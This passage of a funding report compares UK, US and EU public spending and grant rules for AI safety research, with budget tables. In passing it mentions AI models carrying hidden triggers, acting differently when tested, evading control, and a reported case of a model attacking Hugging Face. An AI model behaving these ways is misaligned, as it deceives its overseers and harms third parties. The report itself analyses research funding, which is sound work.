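The main objection is that AI companies are helping to pay for research into the dangers of their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have a commercial interest in how regulators and customers see those dangers. They may prefer research that makes their systems easier to control over research that suggests those systems should not be built. Researchers who hope for a company's money or computing in the future may also avoid subjects it would dislike, even if the company never interferes with a grant.

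People with ties to the companies also advise the project. The government lists Zico Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reported. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. There are potential conflicts outside the companies too, since Yoshua Bengio advises the fund and founded LawZero, which received a grant from it. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, and doesn't mention them in its account of the selection process. It also doesn't name the members of the panel or the selection board there, so outsiders can't check how separate they are from the advisers.

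AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, and it keeps research sponsors off the final panel so that they can't argue for proposals they helped to write. These rules deal well with favouritism by AISI's own staff, but they do less to prevent influence from funders. OpenAI says that its money doesn't influence the selection process, but that process allows each funder to apply its own scoring and terms.

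The publication terms are the weakest part of AISI's grants. AISI told applicants that any limits on publishing their results would depend on the type of project and who funded it, and that they should check with the funder before releasing anything. Some limits may be justified, since some findings could help attackers and investors may want to protect a product. But a researcher who finds a serious flaw in a company's model should not need that company's permission to publish. AISI could prevent this by barring companies from restricting publication in any grant they help fund.

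The risk is probably modest for the first round, because much of the work is mathematics or economic theory that applies to AI systems in general and is unlikely to embarrass a particular company. It would be more serious if AISI used the same funding model to pay outside groups to test commercial systems, because a funder could lose customers over a bad result. Publishing which funder paid for each grant, and on what terms, would let readers judge the conflict in each project and see how much of the £27 million is public money.

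## What the US government spends through CAISI and other agencies

CAISI has had about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress for $27–28 million, but in late November 2026 a stopgap law was still holding spending near the 2026 level. CAISI doesn't appear to run a grant programme. American researchers seeking federal money for AI safety have to apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the research agencies that serve the military and intelligence services.

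### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2026 was the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In March 2025, Congress extended the 2024 arrangements, including those for what was then the AI Safety Institute, to the end of September instead of writing a new budget for 2025, as Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025) explains. The institute started out within NIST, whose overall budget had fallen by more than 10% in 2024. If prices rose by 3% a year, $10 million bought about 6% less in 2026 than in 2024.

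For fiscal 2026, Congress instructed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Congress also restricted agencies from moving money between activities without its approval, so NIST can't freely add to CAISI's budget from the other $45 million.

CAISI's budget is $10 million of the $55 million. The rest pays for NIST's other work on measuring AI systems, which belongs in the broad count. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) distinguishes the two sums. But in a statement on the 2026 law, the group described the larger one as "up to $55 million", although $55 million is the minimum.

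Sources also differ on whether CAISI has $10 million or $11 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the centre an "existing base" of $11 million, $1 million more than Congress allowed for 2026. The difference is probably an accounting adjustment. In American budgeting, the base is the current year's money plus an allowance for rising pay and prices. NIST's allowance for all its AI work is $947,000, which would bring CAISI's $10 million to almost exactly $11 million if all of it went to CAISI. This is an inference, and it may be wrong, because NIST applied the same rate of about 1.7% to all its laboratory programmes, which would make CAISI's proportionate share less than $200,000.

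The same adjustment may explain why NIST has published two totals for its 2027 request. The written submission adds $16 million to the $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, adds $17 million to the same base, for a total of $28 million. NIST's AI budget would rise by $17 million from its 2026 level, but $947,000 of that is the allowance. If the $11 million base already includes the allowance, the presentation counts it twice and $27 million is the better figure.

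All of these are budgeted or requested sums. In fiscal 2025 NIST committed only $38.2 million of its $51 million for AI. For 2026 it planned to commit $70 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, and most of the extra was presumably left over from 2025. CAISI may have followed the same pattern, spending less than its $10 million in one year and more in the next, but NIST's spending table doesn't list the centre separately.

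### What the administration asked for

The administration wants to more than double CAISI's budget while cutting NIST's by 54%, from $1.847 billion to $853.9 million. Two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added for 2026. Excluding those projects, NIST's budget would fall by 28%, from about $1.184 billion. The request would end a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers and cut $114.7 million from NIST's laboratories.

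AI is the only area of NIST's research that would get an increase. Quantum research would lose 32% and biotechnology 35% of their adjusted 2026 budgets. Cybersecurity and privacy would lose $4.5 million. Some of that work belongs in the broad count of AI safety spending, so the gain is a little smaller there than in the narrow count.

About $11 million of the $16 million increase for CAISI is for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. This clearly fits the narrow count. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Some of those evaluations may deal with dangerous capabilities, but testing a model's political slant would not be safety research on the narrow definition. Leaving out all $5 million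 would reduce the request to $22 million, still more than twice what CAISI has now.

NIST would use the increase to create 34 posts. It budgets for 25 full-time-equivalent staff in the first year because posts take time to fill. Most of the scientists and engineers would earn between $144,000 and $169,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI could use more resources, but experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants people to join for limited "tours of duty". Recruitment could hold CAISI back even if Congress provides all the money.

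NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it, which works out at $4 million for each extra report. Published reports probably aren't CAISI's main product, since the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If they were, the increase would be very poor value. The target is a weak measure of what the public would get for the money, because it doesn't count unpublished tests or show whether a developer fixed anything as a result.

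### What Congress has done so far

The House Appropriations Committee's spending bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), reached the full House on 15 May 2026. It would keep the manufacturing programme and give NIST about $1.3 billion, or $1.025 billion without local projects. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts funding for NIST's laboratories at $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026 and slightly below the administration's request. To give CAISI its full increase within that total, NIST would have to make cuts elsewhere in its laboratories similar to those the administration proposed.

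The Senate was slower. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from an association of social science organisations, reported in May that the Senate committee hoped to start considering its bills in June. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released them on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives NIST $1.1 billion and has no figure for CAISI. It also doesn't specify whether the $1.1 billion includes local projects. NIST's total would fall by about 40% if it does and about 7% if it doesn't.

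Neither chamber's total for NIST determines what CAISI gets. In 2026 the explanatory statement that accompanied the law gave the centre's sum, and for 2027 the places to look are the House committee's report and the NIST part of the Senate committee's statement. By mid-November the Senate committee had not debated its bills, and its chair, Susan Collins, had not announced a date for doing so, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

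The government is running on a stopgap law, known as a continuing resolution, which President Trump signed on 2 September and which lasts until 11 December. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), citing Congress's research service, describes military construction funding as largely at 2026 levels. If the same applies to CAISI, the centre will receive about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October, instead of over $5 million at the requested level. Agencies usually can't expand programmes under a stopgap, so most of the 34 new posts will probably have to wait.

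Neenan (2026), in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, thought Congress might pass another stopgap instead of full-year bills. The White House has since sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants in the next stopgap, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, which mentions munitions, a battleship and missile defence. An exception for CAISI would let it grow before the full budget passes. Without one, repeated stopgaps could leave it with $10 million for a fourth year, as happened to the institute in 2025.

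| Measure | Sum for CAISI | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 law | Up to $10m | Enacted January 2026 |
| Stopgap law | About $10m a year, if held at the 2026 rate | In force to 11 December |
| Administration's 2027 request | $27m ($28m in the NIST presentation) | Proposal to Congress |
| House spending bill | Not set by the NIST total | Approved in committee |
| Senate spending bill | None in the summary | Draft, awaiting committee debate |
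| H.R. 9363 | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | Approved in committee; provides no money |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100m a year | Withdrawn |

### H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363, which is separate from these spending bills, would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. It would also put the centre, which began under an executive order, into law. That could matter more in the long run than the money, because a future administration would need Congress to abolish CAISI, although it could still underfund the centre or appoint a director who disliked its work.

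If passed unchanged, the bill would authorise $20 million, which is $7 million less than the president has asked Congress to appropriate for 2027, even though the bill's supporters all want CAISI to have more. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed. He held back because he didn't want the sum to endanger the bill's later progress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, would have supported the $100 million amendment.

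Obernolte withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire, because the right number was also unclear, Roll Call reported. An earlier draft from the House Science Committee (2026) provided for a study of the centre's funding and of whether it should become an agency within the Commerce Department. A study seems a sensible way to settle the amount, but it would take time, and CAISI's workload is growing now. At the July hearing, Obernolte pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and again said the centre needed close to $100 million a year.

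With $100 million, CAISI would have more than the published budget of the UK's AISI. An industry group quoted by Senator Todd Young's office in support of a related Senate bill says AISI has ten times CAISI's staff and funding, which somewhat overstates the funding gap.

### How much CAISI would pay to outsiders

NIST's breakdown of the requested increase gives the best indication of how CAISI would divide its money between in-house work and outside funding.

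| Use of the $16.1 million increase | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $5.1m | 32% |
| Equipment, supplies, communications and utilities | $4.4m | 27% |
| Research and development contracts | $3.0m | 18% |
| Other services, from companies and other agencies | $2.7m | 17% |
| Grants, subsidies and contributions | $0.8m | 5% |
| Travel, transport and printing | $0.1m | 1% |

Grants and research contracts total $3.8 million, or 24% of the increase. The contracts may go to firms that build testing tools rather than to independent researchers, and the government would choose the subjects. A university group that loses a philanthropic grant could replace it only from the $829,000 for grants, which would cover one award of the Alignment Project's average size with about a third left over.

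The breakdown covers only new money that Congress hasn't provided. The Commerce Department's list of CAISI's functions doesn't include making grants, so the safest entry in the outside-funding column for the existing $10 million is zero, with a note that some of the budget may go on research contracts. NIST does make grants elsewhere, including $11.6 million in fiscal 2025 and a planned $27.5 million in 2026 from the part of its budget that covers AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. But NIST doesn't split those sums by subject, and none of the money should count as CAISI's without evidence that CAISI awarded it.

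### The National Science Foundation

NSF funds university research across the sciences, and its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was the clearest example of federal grants for AI safety in the narrow sense. NSF launched the programme with Open Philanthropy in 2023 and offered $20 million over two years. The grants were for research into how to guarantee that systems that learn from data stay safe, even in conditions their designers didn't foresee. In October 2023, NSF announced the first awards, which totalled $10.9 million.

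One round of a single NSF programme therefore gave outside researchers more than CAISI's entire annual budget. Some of that money came from Open Philanthropy, so under the rule for pooled funds only NSF's share counts as public funding. The programme was still a useful model, because Open Philanthropy could draw on NSF's reviewers and university links, and NSF got extra money for a subject that few of its programmes covered directly.

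The call for proposals covered only 2023 and 2024, and NSF doesn't appear to have replaced it with another programme devoted to AI safety. Researchers can still apply to its wider programmes in AI, computer science and cybersecurity, where they compete with proposals to make AI faster or more useful. NSF's accounts don't show how much of this funding went to safety. The science committee has also approved a bill that would require NSF to support training for people who build trustworthy AI systems, but like H.R. 9363 it would not itself provide money.

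NSF provides some of its support as computing. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot that began in 2024, gives academics access to computers, data and software. Congress provided $30 million for it in fiscal 2026, and the House science committee voted 29–0 to make it permanent. Its supporters argue that without shared computing, only large companies will be able to study advanced AI. Safety researchers benefit from it, but so do many others, so it should be listed beside the cash totals as in-kind support, without counting all $30 million as safety funding.

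NSF is so large that even a small share spent on safety would be important. Its fiscal 2026 budget is $8.75 billion, and 0.1% of that would be $8.75 million, close to CAISI's entire budget. The Senate committee would keep NSF's budget roughly stable in 2027, at $8.8 billion. However, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told Congress in July that overall federal research funding was set to fall that year. The $5 billion in the headline is for using AI in scientific research, so it belongs in neither the narrow nor the broad count.

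The fall may not be as deep as the administration wants. For fiscal 2026 it proposed cutting the science agencies by between 24% and 57%, but Congress rejected most of that, and the final bill passed the House by 397 votes to 28. NSF's total budget may therefore be more stable than the annual requests suggest, though nobody can predict what it will spend on AI safety.

### DARPA and IARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities to do high-risk research for the military. Several of its programmes overlap with AI safety. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which began in 2019, funded defences against inputs designed to fool a system, such as a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign. A later programme, AI Quantified, funds research into mathematical ways to establish what a system can and can't do. Another, SABER, pays for teams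 that attack military AI systems to find their weaknesses.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does similar work for the intelligence services. Its TrojAI programme funded ways to detect hidden "Trojans", which change a model's behaviour only when it receives a particular input. The narrow count includes a similar problem, which is how to tell whether a model that passes its safety tests will act differently later. IARPA's BENGAL programme studies weaknesses in large language models, including the ways they can mislead an analyst.

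Most of this belongs in the broad count. AI Quantified and TrojAI are the strongest candidates for the narrow count, since their methods could apply to advanced systems in general. But DARPA and IARPA choose projects that would be useful to soldiers and analysts, and a method that works on a small image classifier may not work on a frontier model. A researcher who wants to study loss of control for its own sake would have to fit the proposal to a military need.

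DARPA's yearly budget justification gives figures for individual programmes, so someone could estimate its annual safety spending by deciding which programmes count as safety and adding them up. IARPA's budget is classified. The "more than $2 billion" that DARPA announced in 2018 for its AI Next campaign would be a misleading figure to use, because it covered several years and the campaign was mostly about making AI more capable. Until someone separates the safety programmes from the rest, it's better to list DARPA and IARPA without a total than to give a precise number that mixes safety with other work.

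The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA programme, run with CAISI and NSF, on three subjects central to technical AI safety: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control of AI systems and robustness against attack. The recommendation came with no money, so the programme should be counted as spending only once DARPA signs contracts.

### The new mission and the grant rules

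CAISI's new name and mission in June 2025 changed what its budget was for, but not its size. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that the old approach held back American companies. The centre gained a stronger role in assessing Chinese models and promoting American ones, and the 2027 request describes its purpose partly as "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

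Critics feared that a centre with this purpose would be reluctant to publish bad news about American models. They also worried about research on discrimination and other social harms. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST, in a new research agreement, had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked the institute's outside partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The critics' case is weaker on testing for weapons and cyber risks, which has continued and matters most when counting safety money in the narrow sense. But the episode showed that a new administration can redirect an institute within months, without asking Congress to change its budget.

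Grants to outside researchers face a more direct risk. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, which requires political appointees to review grants before agencies award them. Expert reviewers can still advise, but the appointees must use their own judgement and check that each award advances the president's priorities. The order also directs the White House budget office to revise government-wide grant rules so that agencies can end a grant early if it no longer serves their priorities.

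The administration argues that taxpayers' money had gone to wasteful and ideological projects, and to some dangerous research, and that officials who answer to an elected president should be able to stop this. The Senate Appropriations Committee shares part of the concern. In its statement on the 2027 bill, it complains of "a lack of accountability and oversight of grant funding" in many agencies. It wants inspectors general to review whether grantees spent the money properly, which would leave the choice of research to others.

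Opponents of the order, including university groups and Democrats in Congress, object that appointees lack the knowledge to judge research and may reject good proposals for political reasons. Early termination of grants is probably the bigger problem for AI safety. A laboratory that hires two researchers on a three-year grant has to pay them in the third year even if the agency's priorities have changed. NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants in the spring of 2025, many of them on diversity or misinformation. Work on robustness or biological threats fits the current priorities and looks fairly secure. Studies of bias in AI systems, which some broad counts of AI safety work include, are at much greater risk, though the reverse could be true under a president with different priorities.

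The 2027 budget also applies new government-wide guidance that bars grantees from using federal money to publish their results unless a law requires publication or an agency approves the cost in advance. NIST defends the rule in its submission as a way to stop charging taxpayers several times for the same research. The effect on AI safety should be small, because researchers in the field can post most of their papers online for free. It would be more serious if agencies used the approval step to discourage unwelcome findings, but as NIST describes the rule, researchers may still publish at their own expense.

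## What the EU spends through the AI Office and its research programmes

The clearest EU spending on AI safety is a group of contracts that the AI Office put out to tender in 2025, worth an estimated €9 million over three years, or about €3 million a year. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, puts around €1.5 billion a year into AI, but its headline budgets don't list safety separately, and most of the money pays for building or using AI.

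### Contracts and grants

Under a contract, the Commission decides what it needs, asks for bids and pays the winner to deliver it. A group that already knows how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen could sell that skill this way. Researchers who want to find out whether a new training method makes models more honest would need a grant, which lets them propose their own project within a topic the Commission sets.

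Researchers also have more freedom to publish under a grant than under a contract. The AI Office wants its contractors to build tests that the Commission can keep private, presumably because a developer that saw the questions could train a model to pass. Holders of Horizon Europe grants normally own their results and must make their papers free to read.

Contractors quote a price that can include a profit. Horizon Europe grants usually cover all the eligible costs of a university or non-profit, but grants from Digital Europe, which funds the use of digital technology, often cover only half. A small charity with no other income would struggle to find the rest.

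Some Digital Europe grants are almost as prescriptive as contracts. In 2024 the European Commission offered one for a pilot of "Union Testing Facilities", which would help national authorities check whether AI systems on the market comply with the AI Act. Applicants could choose their methods, but the winner had to produce a validated set of testing procedures and tools, training material for the authorities, and recommendations for permanent facilities. The pilot belongs in the broad count because the authorities check many kinds of AI products, most of them far less capable than the systems AISI tests.

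### The AI Office's tender

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk or restrict the model. The AI Office wanted outside help with the monitoring and testing that inform such decisions. The Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), divides this work into six lots, and SamuelK's *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025) gives a value for each.

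| Lot | Estimated value | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8m | Narrow |
| Cyber offence | €2.0m | Narrow |
| Loss of control | €1.8m | Narrow |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2m | Narrow |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2m | Broad |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08m | Narrow |
| Total | €9.08m | €7.88m narrow |

The sociotechnical lot is a borderline case because it deals with general-purpose models, as the others do, but its subjects include bias, discrimination and threats to free speech, which the narrow count leaves out. If all the contracts last three years, as at least two do, the lots in the narrow count are worth about €2.6 million a year.

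The tender's total is slightly uncertain. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave €9.08 million before the tender opened, but licitatia.ro's procurement listing of 10 July 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives €9.33 million. The Commission may have added €250,000 between its advance notice and the formal invitation to bid. Both figures are estimates from before any bids arrived, so the signed contracts may be worth less. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* says the money comes from Digital Europe, so adding the tender to that programme's total would count it twice.

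Contractors on the five risk lots first hold workshops with the Office's staff to work out how a model could cause a particular harm and set thresholds to guide the tests. They then build private tests, fit existing public ones into the same framework and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. The Office can also order red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Contractors also brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents, though the mix of work varies by lot. This is useful safety work, but the contracts wouldn't fund research into safer ways of training models.

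FAR.AI, an American non-profit, leads the group that won the CBRN lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. At the lot's estimated value, the six organisations share €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 each, which would pay for about one researcher per organisation. FAR.AI and its two partners presumably get more than the subcontractors.

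The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks, which began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis has four partner organisations, including the Dutch research body TNO, and draws on academics from Leiden and Oxford. Their €400,000 a year averages €80,000 for each of the five organisations, before any payment to the academics. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Readers can check the Commission's award notice for the lead contractors on the other four lots and the final prices.

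SamuelK, who works for a firm that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, had complained that AI tenders usually go to "the same standard consultants" because they know the paperwork. The two results only partly support this. The sociotechnical lot went to a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models, but specialist safety groups won the CBRN lot. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, and said every bidder needed at least one substantial past project to show. A new research group would therefore do better to join a bid than to lead one.

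SecureBio (2026) describes the CBRN contract as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. CAISI therefore spends some money on outside experts, which the American figures do not show.

The AI Office probably spends more on its own safety staff than on these contracts. It has over 140 employees, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If each of those 40 costs €130,000 a year with overheads, which is a guess, the unit costs about €5.2 million a year. Adding the narrow lots brings the Office's yearly safety spending to roughly €8 million, about a third of which goes to outside contractors.

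Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the staff numbers in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. He had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Their expertise is reassuring about cybersecurity, one of the main risks, but less so about loss of control or biological weapons, where the Office will probably depend more on contractors. The contractors also had little time to prepare. The European Commission (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the rules on models, about seven months after Technopolis began work.

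The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, also uses outside experts. In 2025 it published a set of their reports to inform the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. One, listed by the JRC (2025), examines what safety benchmarks can contribute to judging systemic risk. Such reports probably cost little compared with the tender, but they count as funding for outside work if the Commission paid for them.

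The AI Office doesn't appear to have opened a second safety tender since. The same directorate issued the European Commission's *AI for Public Good* (2026), but that buys AI systems for diagnosing breast and prostate cancer and for running electricity grids. Neither count should include it, so a total of the directorate's contracts would overstate its safety spending.

### Why the headline sums mislead

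The sums for research grants are much larger but harder to use in this comparison. Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU digital funding, puts the Horizon Europe work programme for 2026 and 2027 at €14 billion. Digital topics in the part of the programme for digital technology, industry and space are allocated an indicative €678.3 million, or just under 5% of the total. That amount is budgeted over two years and covers much besides AI.

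In January 2026 the Commission opened two calls worth €307.3 million, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026). The larger, at €221.8 million, is for "trustworthy" AI services, data services and the EU's strategic autonomy. Not all of that belongs in the broad count of AI safety money, because the call also pays for robotics, quantum technology, photonics (technology that uses light, for example to carry data) and virtual worlds. Even the AI projects may aim to get companies to adopt AI rather than to make it safer.

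RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is a virtual institute meant to bring together computing, data and funding for scientists who use AI. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) puts the pilot's funding from Horizon Europe at €107 million and lists better cancer treatments and earthquake predictions among the aims. Safety researchers might benefit from the computing, but the money is for science done with AI, so it belongs in neither count.

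RAISE funding is also easy to count more than once. In October 2025, EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* described five planned funding topics as the foundation for the institute. Ideal-ist gives €90 million for the AI in Science call. These two figures and the €107 million in CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* probably describe the same pilot in overlapping ways, and adding all three would give €297 million. The CEPIS article also reports a further €600 million from Horizon Europe for access to AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. This money pays for computing for science in general.

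The EU also supports companies building advanced AI. In 2026, the Commission ran a competition for a European model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won and will build an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. The support as a whole is for making a capable model, so it should stay out of both counts unless the consortium publishes a separate budget for safety work, such as the testing the developers will presumably do before release.

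Dataconomy reported that the Commission wants to double Horizon Europe's yearly investment in AI to more than €3 billion, which implies that the programme now spends about €1.5 billion a year. If safety received 1% of that, an invented share as in the UKRI example, it would get €15 million a year, five times the yearly value of the AI Office's tender.

To find the real share, a researcher would have to go through the topics in the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025), whose part on digital technology, industry and space alone runs to 314 pages. They would then have to look up the winning projects in CORDIS, the Commission's public database of research grants, which gives each project's budget, partners and dates. This second step matters more, because two projects funded under the same topic can differ in whether they count as safety research, but it can't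 be done until the Commission has signed the grants.

### Where two funded projects fall

SAFEXPLAIN, a Horizon Europe project that began in 2022, is an example of what the broad count includes. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center led six partners working on AI for cars, trains and satellites, with about €3.9 million over three years. Engineers in those industries have to show that a system is safe before anyone may use it, and the usual standards assume they can trace why software behaves as it does. That is difficult with deep learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from examples. The project developed ways to explain the AI's decisions and to design the surrounding system so that a mistake doesn't cause an accident.

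This is safety research, and it may save lives. The narrow count excludes it because a component that detects pedestrians has little in common with a general-purpose model that could help with a cyberattack or evade human control.

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is more of a borderline case. It began in the same year with about €7.5 million from the EU for three years and brought together 26 universities, institutes and companies under CISPA, a German centre for cybersecurity research. Its subjects included guarantees that a system will withstand attack, methods for training AI without exposing private data, and human oversight of automated decisions. Some of the work on attacks and oversight could apply to advanced models, but the network's test cases included health care, robotics and self-driving cars. The whole grant belongs in the broad count, but including part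 of it in the narrow count would require a breakdown by work package.

A project on whether language models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested would easily count as AI safety research, as would one on controlling an AI agent that its operators don't trust. The word "trustworthy" in a project's title isn't enough to show that it counts, because applicants have an incentive to use the Commission's vocabulary.

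### From a call's budget to one partner's share

A call's budget also seems much larger than the amount any one laboratory will receive. The following example starts from the €221.8 million call, and every later step is an assumption.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the call | – | €221.8m |
| Part for the safety of advanced AI | 5% | €11.1m |
| Each project | Two projects | €5.5m |
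| Each partner | Ten partners | €555,000 |
| Each partner, each year | Four years | €139,000 |

Each partner could then employ one experienced researcher and perhaps a PhD student. The two real projects fall on either side of this level, with SAFEXPLAIN averaging about €215,000 per partner per year and ELSA a little under €100,000. The partner that coordinates a project usually gets more than the average.

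The number of partners is high partly because of the rules. The usual Horizon Europe research grant requires at least three independent organisations from three different countries. These countries must be EU members or have joined the programme, and at least one must be in the EU. Applicants often add more partners to cover every skill and type of user that the call describes. The 2026–27 programme also favours larger projects, according to Innovation News Network's *EU unveils €14bn Horizon Europe work programme*. That suits established universities better than it suits a safety organisation with ten employees.

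The European Research Council, which is part of Horizon Europe, is the main exception. It funds individual researchers, sets no topics and can award up to €2.5 million over five years, and sometimes more. For someone with an original idea about alignment and a strong academic record, its grants are probably the closest EU equivalent to philanthropic funding. The need for a strong record is a serious obstacle in such a young field, and the researcher also needs a host institution in the EU or a participating country.

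EU funding is also slow. Under EU rules, the Commission has five months from the application deadline to tell applicants the result and eight months from the deadline to sign the grant. Calls usually open some months before the deadline, so a year can pass between reading a call and hiring anyone. The AI Office's tender was quicker, with bids due on 25 August 2025 and Technopolis starting work the following January. Either wait is long enough for the AI models described in a proposal to go out of date.

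The odds are also poor, with roughly one proposal in six winning funding in the programme's early years. If ten partners each spend two weeks on a proposal, it takes 20 weeks of work. At that success rate, applicants together spend 120 weeks for each grant won, which is more than two years of one person's time. AISI's Alignment Project accepted a smaller share of its applicants, but most applicants had written only a short expression of interest.

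The Commission has tried to reduce the paperwork by paying half of the 2026–27 call budget as lump sums. It pays an agreed amount when researchers finish a part of the project, and doesn't check each cost. This should help small organisations without an accounts department, but it does little to reduce the work of finding partners and writing the proposal.

Researchers outside the EU can take part on terms that depend on their country. Britain joined Horizon Europe in 2024, so its universities can lead projects and receive EU money. Norway, Switzerland and Israel have also joined, while Canada, New Zealand and South Korea have joined the part that covers digital research. Most low- and middle-income countries qualify for funding automatically. American laboratories can usually join projects but have to bring their own money. The Commission also closes some digital topics to most outsiders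 for reasons of security or strategic autonomy, and these may well include AI topics that interest safety researchers.

Contracts have different rules. SamuelK's firm understood that eligibility to bid for the AI Office's tender depended on the bidder's country, but that organisations from any country could be subcontractors if they passed checks on sanctions and exclusions. He based this partly on a chatbot's summary of the documents, so it isn't a reliable guide to the next tender. The CBRN result is better evidence, because FAR.AI, which has its headquarters in California, leads the consortium, and SecureBio, which is also American, is a full member. They may have bid through European affiliates, but being American didn't exclude them.

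### What may change in 2028

Horizon Europe and Digital Europe both end in 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor to Horizon Europe worth €175 billion over the seven years from 2028, nearly twice the current programme. It also proposed folding Digital Europe into a new European Competitiveness Fund, with about €51 billion for digital technology. Both proposals depend on the overall EU budget, which national governments must agree unanimously, with the European Parliament's consent.

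The headline figures for the new EU budget include no separate amount for AI safety, though the Commission does plan to continue RAISE, which supports AI for science. Moving Digital Europe into a competitiveness fund could hurt safety work. The AI Office's tender used money from that programme, and future safety work would have to compete with projects meant to increase growth. But a much larger budget could leave more money for safety even if safety received a smaller share.

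Much of the public argument has been over whether Europe is spending enough to catch up. *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (Science|Business, 2025), for example, reported worries that RAISE was too small, too slow and too inflexible. The Commission largely treats safety as a matter for regulation. Its 2026 statement on AI and cybersecurity cited developers' legal duty to assess and reduce their models' risks, and argued that the EU must keep investing in its own advanced AI.

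It is reasonable to expect companies that create a risk to pay to reduce it, and a legal duty can make them spend far more than the EU is likely to offer in grants. But a regulator still has to check what companies tell it, and it can only hire independent experts if somebody has paid to train them and keep them in work between contracts. A duty on developers also does nothing for a university group studying a problem that no company wants examined. If Horizon's AI spending does reach €3 billion a year, reserving 1% for that kind of research would provide €30 million a year.

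## What philanthropic funders spend

Philanthropic funders committed roughly $500–550 million to AI safety in 2025. Published plans and estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.5 billion, excluding the OpenAI Foundation and giving by AI companies' staff. Most of the money in both years comes from Coefficient Giving. These totals are less certain than the public budgets, because foundations choose what to publish and some of the largest new grants will take two or three years to spend.

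### Coefficient Giving

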